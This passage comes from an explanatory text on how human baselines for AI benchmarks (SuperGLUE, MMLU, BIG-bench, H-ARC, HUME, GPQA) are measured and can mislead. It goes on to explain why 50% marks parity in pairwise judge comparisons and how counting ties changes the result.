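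The table compares these human scores with the best score on each task among the five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues examined in 2023. For tasks with two measures, the table gives F1.

| Task | Test items people answered | How answers were combined | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 100 of 3,245 | majority of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
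| CB: does the text imply a statement? | 100 of 250 | majority of five | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA: cause or effect of an event | 100 of 500 | majority of five | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC: which answers are true? | 166 of 166 | majority of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD: missing names in news stories | 10,000 of 10,000 | not stated | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE: does one text imply another? | 500 of 3,000 | majority of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
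| WiC: same meaning in two sentences? | 300 of 1,400 | mean of four people | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC: what a pronoun refers to | 146 of 146 | majority of five | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| AX-b: range of linguistic phenomena | 100 of 1,104 | majority of five | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| AX-g: pronouns and gender | 100 of 356 | majority of five | 99.3 | 100.0 |

### When systems passed the baselines

The best GLUE score was 83.9 on 24 May 2019. On 6 June a Microsoft system reached 87.6, half a point above the human baseline. Most of the improvement came from WNLI, where a new method raised the score from 65.1 to 89.0. This added about 2.7 points to the nine-task average, and without it the system would have stayed below the baseline. People still scored higher on WNLI, with 95.9. Microsoft described the result as passing a "conservative estimate" of human performance and as "a milestone toward the goal of understanding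 natural language".

SuperGLUE's human baseline went unbeaten for about a year and a half. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports that a single DeBERTa model from Microsoft scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, compared with 89.8 for people, and that an ensemble of these models had scored 90.3 by 6 January 2021. Google's T5 + Meena system passed the baseline at about the same time.

The single model outscored people on only three of the eight tasks, by 1.4 points on BoolQ, 2.8 on ReCoRD and 9.1 on MultiRC (averaging the two measures where a task has two). It trailed by 0.4 to 4.1 points on the other five. Without MultiRC, people would have averaged 93.1 and the model 91.9. The claim that a machine had passed people on SuperGLUE therefore depended on MultiRC, a reading task on which four annotators had done badly.

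Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI", but also wrote that the model was "by no means" reaching human-level understanding of language. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* noted that a higher average doesn't mean a system has surpassed people on every task. Samuel Bowman, who had worked on both benchmarks, told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that BERT had learned "something substantial about language" but was "definitely not understanding English in a comprehensive and robust way".

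Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, argued that people were still first on both benchmarks if the task scores are combined with a geometric or harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more than an ordinary average does. On SuperGLUE, the geometric mean is 88.7 for people and 87.6 for DeBERTa. But people lead here because the calculation includes the two diagnostic sets, which the official average leaves out, rather than because of the type of mean. On the eight official tasks alone, DeBERTa has the higher geometric mean, at about 89.9 to 89.1. With all ten, people lead even on an ordinary average, by 89.4 to 88.3.

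### The 2023 audit

By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on SuperGLUE. Declerck and colleagues examined how the human scores were obtained and concluded that these scores couldn't support claims of superhuman performance. They added that the evidence doesn't show that people are still better either.

Systems are counted as ahead on six of the ten tasks, including both diagnostics, but the win on AX-g is doubtful. The human score of 99.3 there is a *gender parity score*, the share of sentence pairs on which the answer stays the same when a pronoun changes gender. As Wang and colleagues warned, a program that gives the same answer to everything gets 100. The only one of the five systems to beat people on AX-g scored 100, and it scored −0.4 on AX-b, where 0 is chance level. A crude baseline that averages word representations has the same two scores. It would be fairer to count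 systems as ahead on five of the eight tasks that count.

The audit's most prominent criticism is that people and systems answered different items. On BoolQ, people were given 3% of the questions that systems answered. This makes the human score imprecise but not necessarily unfair, since a random sample is as likely to be too easy as too hard.

A more serious problem is that the overall human baseline averages scores calculated in different ways. Most tasks use a majority vote, while WiC uses the mean of individual scores. A majority vote usually scores higher than the individual voters, so people's 80% on WiC and 89% on BoolQ are not directly comparable.

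Annotator pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for ReCoRD to $23.75 for the tasks that Wang and colleagues tested themselves, and the rate for MultiRC is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have contributed to the large gap between people and systems on ReCoRD. That seems reasonable, but nobody has tested it by rerunning the task at a higher rate.

They also found faulty gold labels, which lower careful readers' scores. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the gold answer to "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is yes. In a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is labeled correct and "The object's mass" is labeled incorrect.

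Random errors in the gold labels lower systems' scores too, but systems can learn errors that follow a pattern. In one CB item, a speaker says "I don't think they've ever made a movie", and the gold label treats "they have made a movie" as false. A careful reader might say the speaker doesn't know. Declerck and colleagues found that statements following "don't think" usually have this label, so a system can learn the pattern from the training examples. They looked for errors mainly in tasks with suspiciously low human scores and did not estimate how common such errors are.

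### Testing the WiC labels

WiC's gold labels come from example sentences in dictionaries and similar resources. Two uses of a word count as the same meaning if they illustrate the same sense. Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen in 2022 to see whether readers without a dictionary would agree with the labels.

| Word | Sentences | Gold label | Votes for "same" | Votes for "different" |
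|---|---|---|---|---|
| line | "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead." / "A dedicated line." | same | 11 | 14 |
| love | "A mother's love is not easily shaken." / "The theater was her first love." | different | 9 | 16 |
| work | "This dough does not work easily." / "Work the phones." | different | 9 | 16 |
| fall | "Fall asleep." / "She fell to pieces after she lost her work." | same | 7 | 17 |
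| picture | "a depressing picture of life in Poland" / "no clear picture of himself or his world" | different | 18 | 7 |
| take | "Do you take sugar in your coffee?" / "A reading was taken" (of earth tremors) | different | 4 | 21 |

The majority matched the gold label on three of the six items. Of the 149 individual votes, 78 (52%) matched it, about what coin flips would give. On "picture", even the majority vote of 25 language technology people would count as a human error.

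Six items are far too few to show how much of WiC has this problem. The three items where the majority disagreed with the label are also on the audit's list of problematic items, so they may not be typical. The annotators scored 80% on random WiC items, which suggests that most are much clearer.

In *WiC is Not WSD* (2026), Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, including both creators of WiC, wrote new WiC-style items from dictionary examples and tested six open models on them. Annotators then reviewed 140 answers that had been counted as errors and judged the model right in 76. On an easier set with broader distinctions between senses, they judged the model right in 39 of 120. The annotators read each model's explanation before deciding, which may have made them more lenient, and they didn't review answers that matched the gold label. Still, the results suggest that a score on fine-grained items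 like these depends heavily on whether someone divides senses the way the dictionary does.

### How far a score on 100 items can be off

If people get a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen items right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For BoolQ, *p* is 0.89 and *n* is 100. The square root is 0.031, so the margin is 6.1 percentage points. If the same kind of workers had voted on all 3,245 questions, their score could plausibly have been between 83% and 95%. The best system's 92.4% is within that range, so its lead of 3.4 points could be due to which 100 questions the workers happened to get.

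The gap is larger on MultiRC. The task is scored by F1, which isn't a simple share of items, and by exact match, which is the share of questions with every answer option marked correctly. On exact match, people got 51.9% and DeBERTa got 63.7%. With 166 questions, the margin of error on the human score is 7.6 points, so DeBERTa is above the human range of 44% to 60%. Wang and colleagues note that the human score comes from only a subset of their MultiRC test set, so people may have answered fewer than 166 questions. DeBERTa would still be outside the margin with as few as 70.

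| Task and measure | People | Items | Margin | System | Inside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, accuracy | 89.0 | 100 | ±6.1 | 92.4 | yes |
| WiC, accuracy | 80.0 | 300 | ±4.5 | 77.7 | yes |
| RTE, accuracy | 93.6 | 500 | ±2.1 | 96.0 | no, barely |
| MultiRC, exact match | 51.9 | 166 | ±7.6 | 63.7 | no |
| ReCoRD, exact match | 91.3 | 10,000 | ±0.6 | 94.1 | no |

When people answered the whole test, as on ReCoRD, the score has no sampling error for those items. The margin then shows how much the score might change with other questions of the same kind. It doesn't cover errors from bad labels or careless work. ReCoRD has by far the smallest margin in the table, and its annotators had the lowest known pay.

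The formula doesn't work for COPA because people got all 100 items right, which makes the margin zero. A group that is right 97% of the time would get a perfect score on 100 items about 5% of the time. The human lead over the best system, 100 to 99.4, is therefore no more certain than the system's lead on BoolQ.

BoolQ is one of eight tasks in the overall average, so its 6.1-point margin alone can move the human average by about 0.8 points. DeBERTa passed that average by 0.1 points, and the combined version passed it by 0.5.

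### Why a rough estimate was good enough at first

The human scores were mainly meant to show how much room for improvement was left. When SuperGLUE came out, people were 18 points ahead of models on average, so an error of about a point in the human average didn't matter. Wang and colleagues needed only 500 answers for most of the tasks they tested themselves. They also published the instructions and the rules for choosing workers, which let Declerck and colleagues identify many of the problems.

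Some of the choices also raised the human scores. Most of the scores are majority votes, and SuperGLUE filtered out weaker workers before the vote. A system that beat such a score therefore probably beat the average crowdworker by more than the published margin, at least on tasks with sound labels.

The baselines also helped show that the benchmarks were nearly exhausted. In January 2021 Bowman told VentureBeat that there was "no reason to believe" SuperGLUE could detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin. That conclusion holds whether people would really score 89 or 91.

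Claims about who was ahead needed more precise human scores. Testing people on 400 BoolQ questions instead of 100 would have shrunk the margin of error to about 3 points, less than a lead of 3.4. This would have required 1,500 more answers from crowdworkers, which would have been fairly cheap. The organisers could also have published each system's score on the 100 questions that people answered, so that an unusually easy or hard sample would have affected both sides. GLUE's organisers had already helped Nangia and Bowman score BERT on a subset chosen by how people had answered.

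## Who counts as average, and which questions are kept

SuperGLUE's small human samples left its baseline uncertain by a few points. On tests of specialist knowledge, the choice of test-takers can change the human score by more than 50 points, and dropping the questions that people get wrong can change it by another ten.

### Two human scores for MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Crowdworkers without specialist training scored 34.5%. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 13% of them.

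The expert score is much higher, at 89.8%, but Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test any experts. Many of the questions come from practice material for real exams, so they used the 95th-percentile scores on those exams, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where they couldn't find a figure, they made "an educated guess".

In 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, above one human score and far below the other. The best models now score more than 90%.

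The 89.8% figure combines estimates for top candidates in 57 subjects, so nobody could be expected to reach it on the whole test. A person who scored 89.8% in one subject and matched the crowdworkers in the other 56 would average about 35.5%.

Later papers made the two scores sound more alike than they are. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher model, lists them as "average human rater" and "average human expert performance". The second label is misleading because the score averages over subjects, and the person in each subject is near the top of the field. A typical doctor or lawyer would presumably score lower.

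*BetterBench* (2024), a scoring scheme for benchmarks, gives full marks for a human score only if the benchmark's creators explain how they measured it, including whether the people were average or expert. In the audit of 101 reports on picture-question benchmarks, Kang and colleagues found that 28% gave a human score without the number of people tested.

### The average person and the best person on BIG-bench

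BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers contributed in 2022. One task is to guess a film from a string of emojis. A team of people also did the tasks and could search the internet. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a news article about the benchmark, reports that the best model beat the average person on some tasks, but no model beat the best person on any task.

The best score in a group tends to rise as more people take part, but the average score does not. If scores on a task are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of five people will score about 72 on average, and the best of 30 about 80.

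Comparing machines with the best humans is normal in some fields. Declerck and colleagues point out that IBM's chess computer played Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, while language researchers often settle for a vaguely estimated "human baseline".

In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, wrote that it did better than "the average performance of people asked to solve the same tasks". The comparison covers 58 BIG-bench tasks, and PaLM saw five worked examples of each. The human score is an average over people and then over tasks, so the claim is that PaLM's overall average was higher. PaLM still lost to the average person on many tasks. According to Synced's *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance* (2022), it beat the average person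 on 65% of BIG-bench tasks.

In the same announcement, Narang and Chowdhery also compared PaLM's 58% on a set of school mathematics problems with a different human average, the 60% solved by children aged 9 to 12.

The tasks on which people were still ahead became a separate benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Its creators excluded every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average person, along with tasks that failed some practical criteria, which left 23 (*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, 2023). Because the tasks were selected this way, people's initial lead on all 23 is weak evidence of how they compared with models on language tasks in general. GPT-4 later did about as well as people or better on 17 of the 23, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

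### H-ARC: average performance and solvability

*H-ARC* has one of the largest human samples of any benchmark study. It recruited 1,729 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to solve ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. Most got five random puzzles from either the 400 training puzzles or the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. They had three attempts at each puzzle and learned after each attempt whether it was right. They earned $10, plus a possible $1 bonus, and spent an average of 23 minutes on the training puzzles or 29 on the evaluation puzzles.

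| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Mean score, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Mean score, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Range for three attempts, allowing for dropouts | 73.3–77.2% | 55.9–68.9% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The scores are given as ranges because many participants left before finishing, including 242 of 946 on the evaluation puzzles. The low end of the range assumes they would have failed every puzzle they skipped, and the high end assumes they would have solved them all. The researchers consider both assumptions unrealistic, but the 13-point range shows how much a human score can depend on how dropouts are counted.

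The sample is large, but the researchers warn that the average describes only how "a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk" will typically do at this rate of pay. They expect that paying only for correct answers, adding time pressure or recruiting from a broader population could change the result.

The researchers distinguish *performance*, which is how well people do on average under particular conditions, from *competence*, which is whether any human can solve the puzzle. At least one person solved 790 of the 800 puzzles, and the researchers think this finding will hold up better than the averages.

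Requiring only that at least one person solve each puzzle is a much easier standard to meet. About ten people tried each puzzle, and if only 30% of people can solve a puzzle, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will. It would be unfair to compare a model's single run with the combined successes of ten people, or a model's best of many runs with the average worker. The models in the study, from 2024, trailed people on both measures, and the better model solved 42% of the evaluation puzzles within two attempts. Developers now test on harder successors such as ARC-AGI-3.

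Some published human scores may be closer to a competent person's score than to an average person's. The published human score on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, is 98.95%. The participants that Kang and colleagues tested got at most 60.6%, even with only two answer options, though they couldn't zoom in. Kang and colleagues note that the published score was only meant to show that the tasks were solvable.

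### HUME: three annotators and 26 comparisons

HUME, a 2026 ICLR paper by El Assadi and colleagues, tests people on tasks designed for *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It uses 16 datasets from a standard benchmark for such models. Some come in several languages, which makes 26 combinations of task and language.

Three of the paper's co-authors, all men aged 20 to 35, did all the annotation. Each English task had two annotators, and each task in Arabic, Russian, Danish or Norwegian had one. They annotated only 20 to 50 items per task.

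Their average of 77.6% put people fourth, behind three of the 13 embedding models, the best of which got 80.1%. Neither figure is a share of correct answers, because each is an average of four different measures:

- accuracy for classification, such as naming the emotion in a post;
- a score for how well groups of texts match the gold groups (clustering);
- a score for how near the top of a list the relevant documents are (reranking);
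- the correlation with gold ratings of how similar two sentences are.

People look better when compared with a typical model than with the best model on each task. They beat the median model on 16 of the 26 combinations, but beat the best of the 13 models on 4. Those four wins were all in languages other than English, so each depends on a single person.

El Assadi and colleagues also calculated 95% confidence intervals for the human scores. For accuracy they used the Wilson interval, which works better on small samples than the simple margin of error used earlier for BoolQ. People scored 45.8% on 48 emotion items, with an interval of 32.6% to 59.7%, well below the best model's 75.4%. For correlations they used Fisher's transformation, which keeps the interval between −1 and 1. On 30 Russian sentence-similarity pairs, people scored 58.7, with an interval of 28.8 to 78.2. The best model's 69.5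 falls inside that interval, so its lead isn't significant.

For English clustering and reranking, the interval is the range between the two annotators' scores. This is usually too narrow, though El Assadi and colleagues call it conservative. The median annotator's score falls between the scores of two randomly chosen annotators only half the time. On one reranking task the annotators scored 83.6 and 86.8, so a model that scored 98.8 counts as significantly different, although a third annotator might have scored well outside that range.

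The best model is ahead of the human interval in 12 of the 26 combinations and behind it in two, both in Arabic. Seven of these 14 results rely on the range between two annotators, which makes the count less reliable.

On tweet sentiment, the two annotators disagreed about 17 of 45 tweets. At least one of them must be wrong on each of those, so their average accuracy can't be above 81.1%. The published human score is 84.4%, so it can't be their average.

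### Models lead most where annotators disagree

El Assadi and colleagues found that models often had their largest leads on tasks where the annotators disagreed. For each task type, the table shows the English tasks with the lowest and highest agreement. Each type uses a different measure of agreement, so scores are only comparable within a type.

| Type | Task | Agreement | People | Best model | Model's lead |
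|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Sentiment of reviews and other texts | 0.24 | 77.5 | 95.5 | 18.0 |
| Classification | Toxic comments | 0.55 | 73.3 | 86.7 | 13.4 |
| Clustering | Scientific papers | 0.00 | 49.2 | 84.6 | 35.4 |
| Clustering | Wikipedia articles on cities | 0.91 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 2.4 |
| Reranking | Wikipedia passages | 0.64 | 82.4 | 90.6 | 8.2 |
| Reranking | News articles | 0.85 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 7.3 |
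| Similarity | STSBenchmark | 0.58 | 80.4 | 90.9 | 10.5 |
| Similarity | STS12 | 0.77 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 0.8 |

The pattern is clearest for clustering and similarity. It is weak for reranking, where the largest lead (13.6 points) is on a task with an agreement of 0.80.

Disagreement between annotators limits their average score, because two people who give different answers can't both match the gold label. On the emotion task, the annotators disagreed on 23 of 48 items, so their average could not have been above 76%, which is close to the best model's score of 75.4%.

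El Assadi and colleagues think that models outscore people on such tasks by reproducing patterns in the labels, not by understanding emotions better. The labels are odd, and one post by someone who feels cheated because their partner plays games all day has the gold label "joy". The researchers also gave the task to nine large language models from 2025, with the same instructions as the annotators, and the models scored between 29% and 43%, below the people's 45.8%. This supports the explanation, since general skill with language didn't help much.

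The paper recommends replacing the datasets for emotions, scientific papers and Russian sentence similarity. That seems reasonable, but without these three, the published scores average about 81.1% for people and 80.7% for the best model, which would move people from fourth place to first.

### Humanity's First Exam: keeping what people get right

Removing individual questions has the same effect. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe a Google benchmark of tasks that are easy for people but that models sometimes fail, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They started with 315 candidate items, and four people answered each one without a calculator, web search or AI. They dropped every item that fewer than three of the four had solved. They then removed items with ambiguous wording, wrong answers or similar faults, which left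 136.

| Items | Number | Correct human answers | Average annotator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 315 | 1,012 of 1,260 | 80.3% |
| Fewer than three of four people right | 64 | 100 of 256 | 39.1% |
| At least three of four people right | 251 | 912 of 1,004 | 90.8% |
| Final set | 136 | 494 of 544 | 90.8% |

The first filter raised the human score by 10.5 points. The later check removed 115 items without changing the score.

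The filter keeps only questions that at least three of four people answered correctly, so the human score on the final set can't fall below 75%. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the people who gave them rather than to the questions, so the filter did not mainly remove faulty questions. In one case, three of the four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

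An item can pass the filter because it is easy or because the four people got lucky. Suppose every item is equally hard and each person has an 80% chance of solving it. About 82% of the items will have at least three correct answers out of four, and the four people will average 87.5% on those items. New people would still average 80% on them, so the extra 7.5 points are luck. But if everyone can solve the same 80% of the items and nobody can solve the rest, the filter keeps only the easy ones, and new people would do as well on them as the first four.

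The published counts suggest that the real items are somewhere in between. All four people solved 159 of the candidates, and exactly three solved 92. We can set aside each person in turn and keep only the items that the other three all solved. Those three have a perfect score on these items by construction, while the person set aside gets

(159 × 4) / (159 × 4 + 92) = 87.4%.

A standard beta-binomial model of varying difficulty, fitted to the same counts, predicts that new people would get about 85% on the questions kept by the filter Kelly and colleagues actually used. On that estimate, roughly half of the 10.5-point rise would disappear.

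The choice between the two human scores affects how many models appear to be ahead. Of the 18 models tested, 12 score above the higher human score of 90.8%, and 16 score above the lower one of 80.3%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, gets 97.8% when it answers each question once. These comparisons are rough, because the models also answered three variants of each item that people never saw. The creators had also picked candidates that at least one of five earlier models had failed, which makes the test harder for models. Kelly and colleagues warn against comparing people's absolute accuracy on the 315 candidates with models' absolute accuracy on the final set.

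The comparison also depends on the mix of subjects. People scored lowest on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76%, where the 18 models averaged 98%. They scored highest on vision, at 84%, where the models averaged 83%. Including more vision tasks would therefore raise people's scores relative to the models'.

### Testing new people on the final questions

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the questions first and then testing people who had no part in choosing them. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, shows how large the bias can be. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how the dataset's creators selected these questions from a larger set of 448, on which experts with or working towards a PhD got 65%. They kept questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most skilled non-experts had got wrong. The expert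 checkers therefore score 100% on the selected questions, and the non-experts' score is artificially low.

For *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to press coverage quoted in Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1*, and OpenAI's o1 model scored 78%. The 30-point drop from the original experts' score may not be entirely due to selection, since the new experts may have been less careful or less well matched to the questions. But o1 could count as ahead of experts only because OpenAI had tested new ones. The best score had reached 95.45% by September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have stopped being informative, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

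If new people are too expensive, researchers can keep the difficult items in the human score. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark about what someone is doing, why, and what they will do next, does this for 320 samples, each answered by three people. Anyone who considers a question unanswerable gets zero for it, and models are scored on the same samples. The paper also reports scores for the samples that most people considered answerable, but only to help separate human mistakes from unclear questions.

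## Why equal quality means 50% in a pairwise comparison

The 50% line follows from symmetry, so it doesn't require any test-takers. The human scores discussed so far were all calculated from people's answers, and they changed when the people or the scoring method changed.

### The symmetry argument

Two journalists, Dana and Eli, each summarise the same newspaper article. Suppose they are equally good in the strong sense that Eli is just as likely as Dana to write any given summary. A judge reads both summaries without knowing who wrote which, then picks the better one or calls a tie.

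Let *w* be the chance that Dana wins, *l* the chance that Eli wins and *t* the chance of a tie. Now imagine that each had written the other's summary. That was just as likely to happen, and the judge, who can't see the names, would have made the same choice between the texts. So for every way that Dana can win, there is an equally likely way for Eli to win, and *w* = *l*. The three chances add up to 1, so

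*w* + *t*/2 = *l* + *t*/2 = 50%.

The judge's taste doesn't affect the result. Even a judge who has terrible taste, or who always prefers the shorter summary, will choose each of these two writers 50% of the time. But the argument holds only under some conditions.

- **The sources are exchangeable.** Equal average quality is not enough. Suppose Dana's summaries always deserve 7 out of 10, while Eli's deserve 8 four times out of five and 3 the rest of the time. Both average 7, but Eli wins 80% of the comparisons.
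- **The judge is blind.** *Half-Blind Tasting* (2020) describes a wine experiment that isolates the effect of knowing the source. People taste from two bottles, one with its label and price showing and one wrapped in brown paper. Both bottles hold the same wine, so any overall preference for one of them comes from the label. A judge who knows that a model wrote one of the summaries could be swayed in the same way.
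- **The order is balanced.** If a judge picks the first of two equally good texts 60% of the time, and the model's text always comes first, equal quality gives the model 60%. If the model's text comes first in half of the comparisons, the average is (60 + 40) / 2 = 50%.

Evaluators can check the last two conditions by comparing a source with itself. For a language model, they could collect two responses to each request and treat one set as the reference responses. If either set wins much more than half of the comparisons, something is wrong with the procedure. Food researchers do something similar with a "placebo" pair of supposedly identical products. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) explains that people's answers about this pair show what to expect when there is no real preference.

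### Three meanings of 50%

A score of 50% can be a very poor result on one benchmark and human level on another. On a yes/no test with equal numbers of each answer, people would get about 50% by flipping a coin. In a pairwise comparison with people, a model that gets 50% has done as well as they have.

A pairwise comparison also gives 50% when the judge can't tell the responses apart. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on product testing, warns that people who can't distinguish two products choose between them by chance. A judge who doesn't understand tax law might split the wins evenly between a good tax memo and a bad one.

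The 50% parity line means equal quality. The judge may still have a firm opinion about every pair, with the model clearly better on half of the tasks and clearly worse on the other half.

Showing each pair again in the opposite order can show whether a 50% result reflects equal quality or an undiscerning judge. A judge with firm opinions will mostly choose the same text. A judge who is guessing will switch about half the time, and one who always picks the first text will switch every time. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, with two older OpenAI models as judges. They compared three models' responses to each instruction, which makes three pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, the order changed the preference in at least one of the three pairs for over 96% of the instructions. A 50% win rate from this judge would be very weak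 evidence about quality.

What a 50% result means also depends on the question readers were asked. *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability* compares three questions that researchers ask about two products: which one people prefer, which one is Brand X, and whether the two are the same. Researchers can ask the same questions about texts. If readers correctly pick the journalist's summary 50% of the time, they can't identify the source, but they may still like one of the summaries much more than the other.

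A result close to 50% is also weak evidence of equality if there are few comparisons. With 100 comparisons and no ties, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, so an observed 50% is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%. For the same statistical accuracy, *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* advises using twice as many assessors to show that two products are similar as to show that they differ.

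### How ties move the line

When two sources are equal and a share *t* of the comparisons are ties, each side wins (1 − *t*)/2. Their wins-or-ties rate is therefore

(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = 50% + *t*/2.

If 20% of comparisons are ties, two equally good sources each have a wins-or-ties rate of 60%. If 60% are ties, each has a rate of 80%. A wins-or-ties rate, such as the GDPval figure of roughly 74%, therefore can't be judged against a 50% line.

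The 87.25% in the earlier example of the alternative annotator test follows the same rule. Two equally good annotators tie on 74.5% of the items, and 50% + 74.5%/2 = 87.25%.

A study of online political discussions shows how much the treatment of ties can change a result. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label whether participants' statements opposed a proposal, supported it or were neutral. To check the labels, they had four graduate students each label the same 40 statements. For each statement, they held out each student in turn and checked whether the model or that student was closer to the average of the other three. The model won 36 of the 160 comparisons, the held-out student won 10, and 114 were ties.

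| How ties count | Calculation | Model's score | Score for equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | (36 + 57) / 160 | 58% | 50% |
| Dropped | 36 / 46 | 78% | 50% |
| Full credit to the model | (36 + 114) / 160 | 94% | 86% |

Goyal and colleagues correctly report that the model "matched or exceeded" the held-out person in 94% of comparisons. But the held-out person also matched or exceeded the model in 124 of the 160 comparisons, or 78%. Two equally good annotators with this many ties would each get 86%, so the model is about 8 points above parity, not the 44 points found by comparing 94% with 50%.

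The unit of comparison also affects the win rate. When Goyal and colleagues averaged the four contests for each statement before picking a winner, the model was closer on 21 statements, the students were closer on 4, and 15 were ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 71%. This is higher than 58% because a statement with one win and three ties now counts as a full win.

The model's lead is probably not due to chance, since a split at least as lopsided as 21–4, in either direction, would happen less than 0.1% of the time if both sides were equally likely to win. But the model could at best tie on the 15 statements where the students all agreed, so its wins all came from statements on which they disagreed. On those, a model can get ahead by giving the most common answer.

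Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare treated and untreated patients in pairs. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* describes the TRILUMINATE trial, in which the treatment had 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. Dividing wins by losses gives 1.48, or 1.28 if half of the ties are first added to each side. The paper favors the second figure because dropping ties exaggerates the effect. These ratios correspond to win rates of 60% and 56%. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* defines *net benefit* as the share of wins minus the share of losses. A win rate that counts ties as half equals 50% plus half the net benefit.

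If ties are dropped, the win rate shows only how often each side wins when there is a winner. That can be useful, but it may be based on few comparisons. In the stance-labelling study, the 78% figure comes from the 46 of 160 comparisons that did not end in a tie.

### Why judges call ties

A draw on one task doesn't necessarily mean two models are equally capable. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer or declare a draw. Draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of the contests in each of three datasets. They were 37% more likely on the questions that GPT-4.1 rated easiest, and 35% more likely on those it rated most objective. The gap in overall skill between the two models had little effect on the likelihood of a draw.

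The choice of tasks can change both kinds of score. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with people, ties 20% and loses 20%. Its win rate, counting each tie as half a win, is 70%, and its wins-or-ties rate is 80%. If the evaluator doubles the length of the test by adding easy tasks that all end in ties, the model wins 30%, ties 60% and loses 10%. Its win rate falls to 60%, and its wins-or-ties rate rises to 90%. The same model now looks closer to people by win rate but further ahead of them by wins-or-ties rate.

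Ties also depend on the judge. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues note in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that many people given two identical samples still report a preference, even when "no preference" is an option. Sung and colleagues report that some people in placebo tests avoid the "no preference" answer altogether.

Counting each tie as half a win keeps such habits from changing the expected win rate, as long as judges who avoid ties choose at random. If coin flips had settled the 114 ties in the stance-labelling study, the model's expected win rate would still be 58%. Its wins-or-ties rate would be expected to drop from 94% to 58%, because there would be no ties left to count.

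### A win rate is an expected percentile

Suppose ten writers and a model each summarise an article, and a judge ranks the model's summary above seven of the writers' summaries. If each comparison is against a writer picked at random from the ten, the model wins 70% of the time. Its win rate is the share of writers it beats, or its *percentile* among them.

If the evaluator always uses the same writer's summary, the model's win rate on this article is 100% if that summary is one of the seven weaker ones and 0% if it is one of the three stronger ones, rather than 70%.

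With many articles, the win rate against randomly chosen writers is the model's average percentile:

win rate = average over tasks of (share of writers beaten + half the share tied).

When people are compared with each other in pairs, their average win rate is 50% because each win for one person is a loss for another. In a group of ten writers, the best beats all nine others and the worst beats none. The average across the group is 4.5 wins out of nine, or 50%.

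The 50% line therefore marks the average human only if the references are a fair sample of people. If they all come from the better half of writers, a text that beats half of the references is better than 75% of all the writers' texts. If the evaluator collects three human texts for each task and keeps the best as the reference, a model of the same standard as the writers will win only 25% of the time, since each of the four texts is equally likely to be the best. With the best of nine, it would win 10% of the time.

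"Better than 70% of writers" is also easy to misread when it is an average. The model might beat 70% of the writers on every article, or it might beat all of them on seven articles out of ten and none on the other three. Both give a win rate of 70%, but an editor choosing a model would probably want to know which was the case.

A percentile doesn't show the size of the differences either. A randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman about 92% of the time, although the average man is less than 10% taller than the average woman. A model whose summaries were always slightly better than everyone else's would have a win rate of 100%.

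### When the judge makes mistakes

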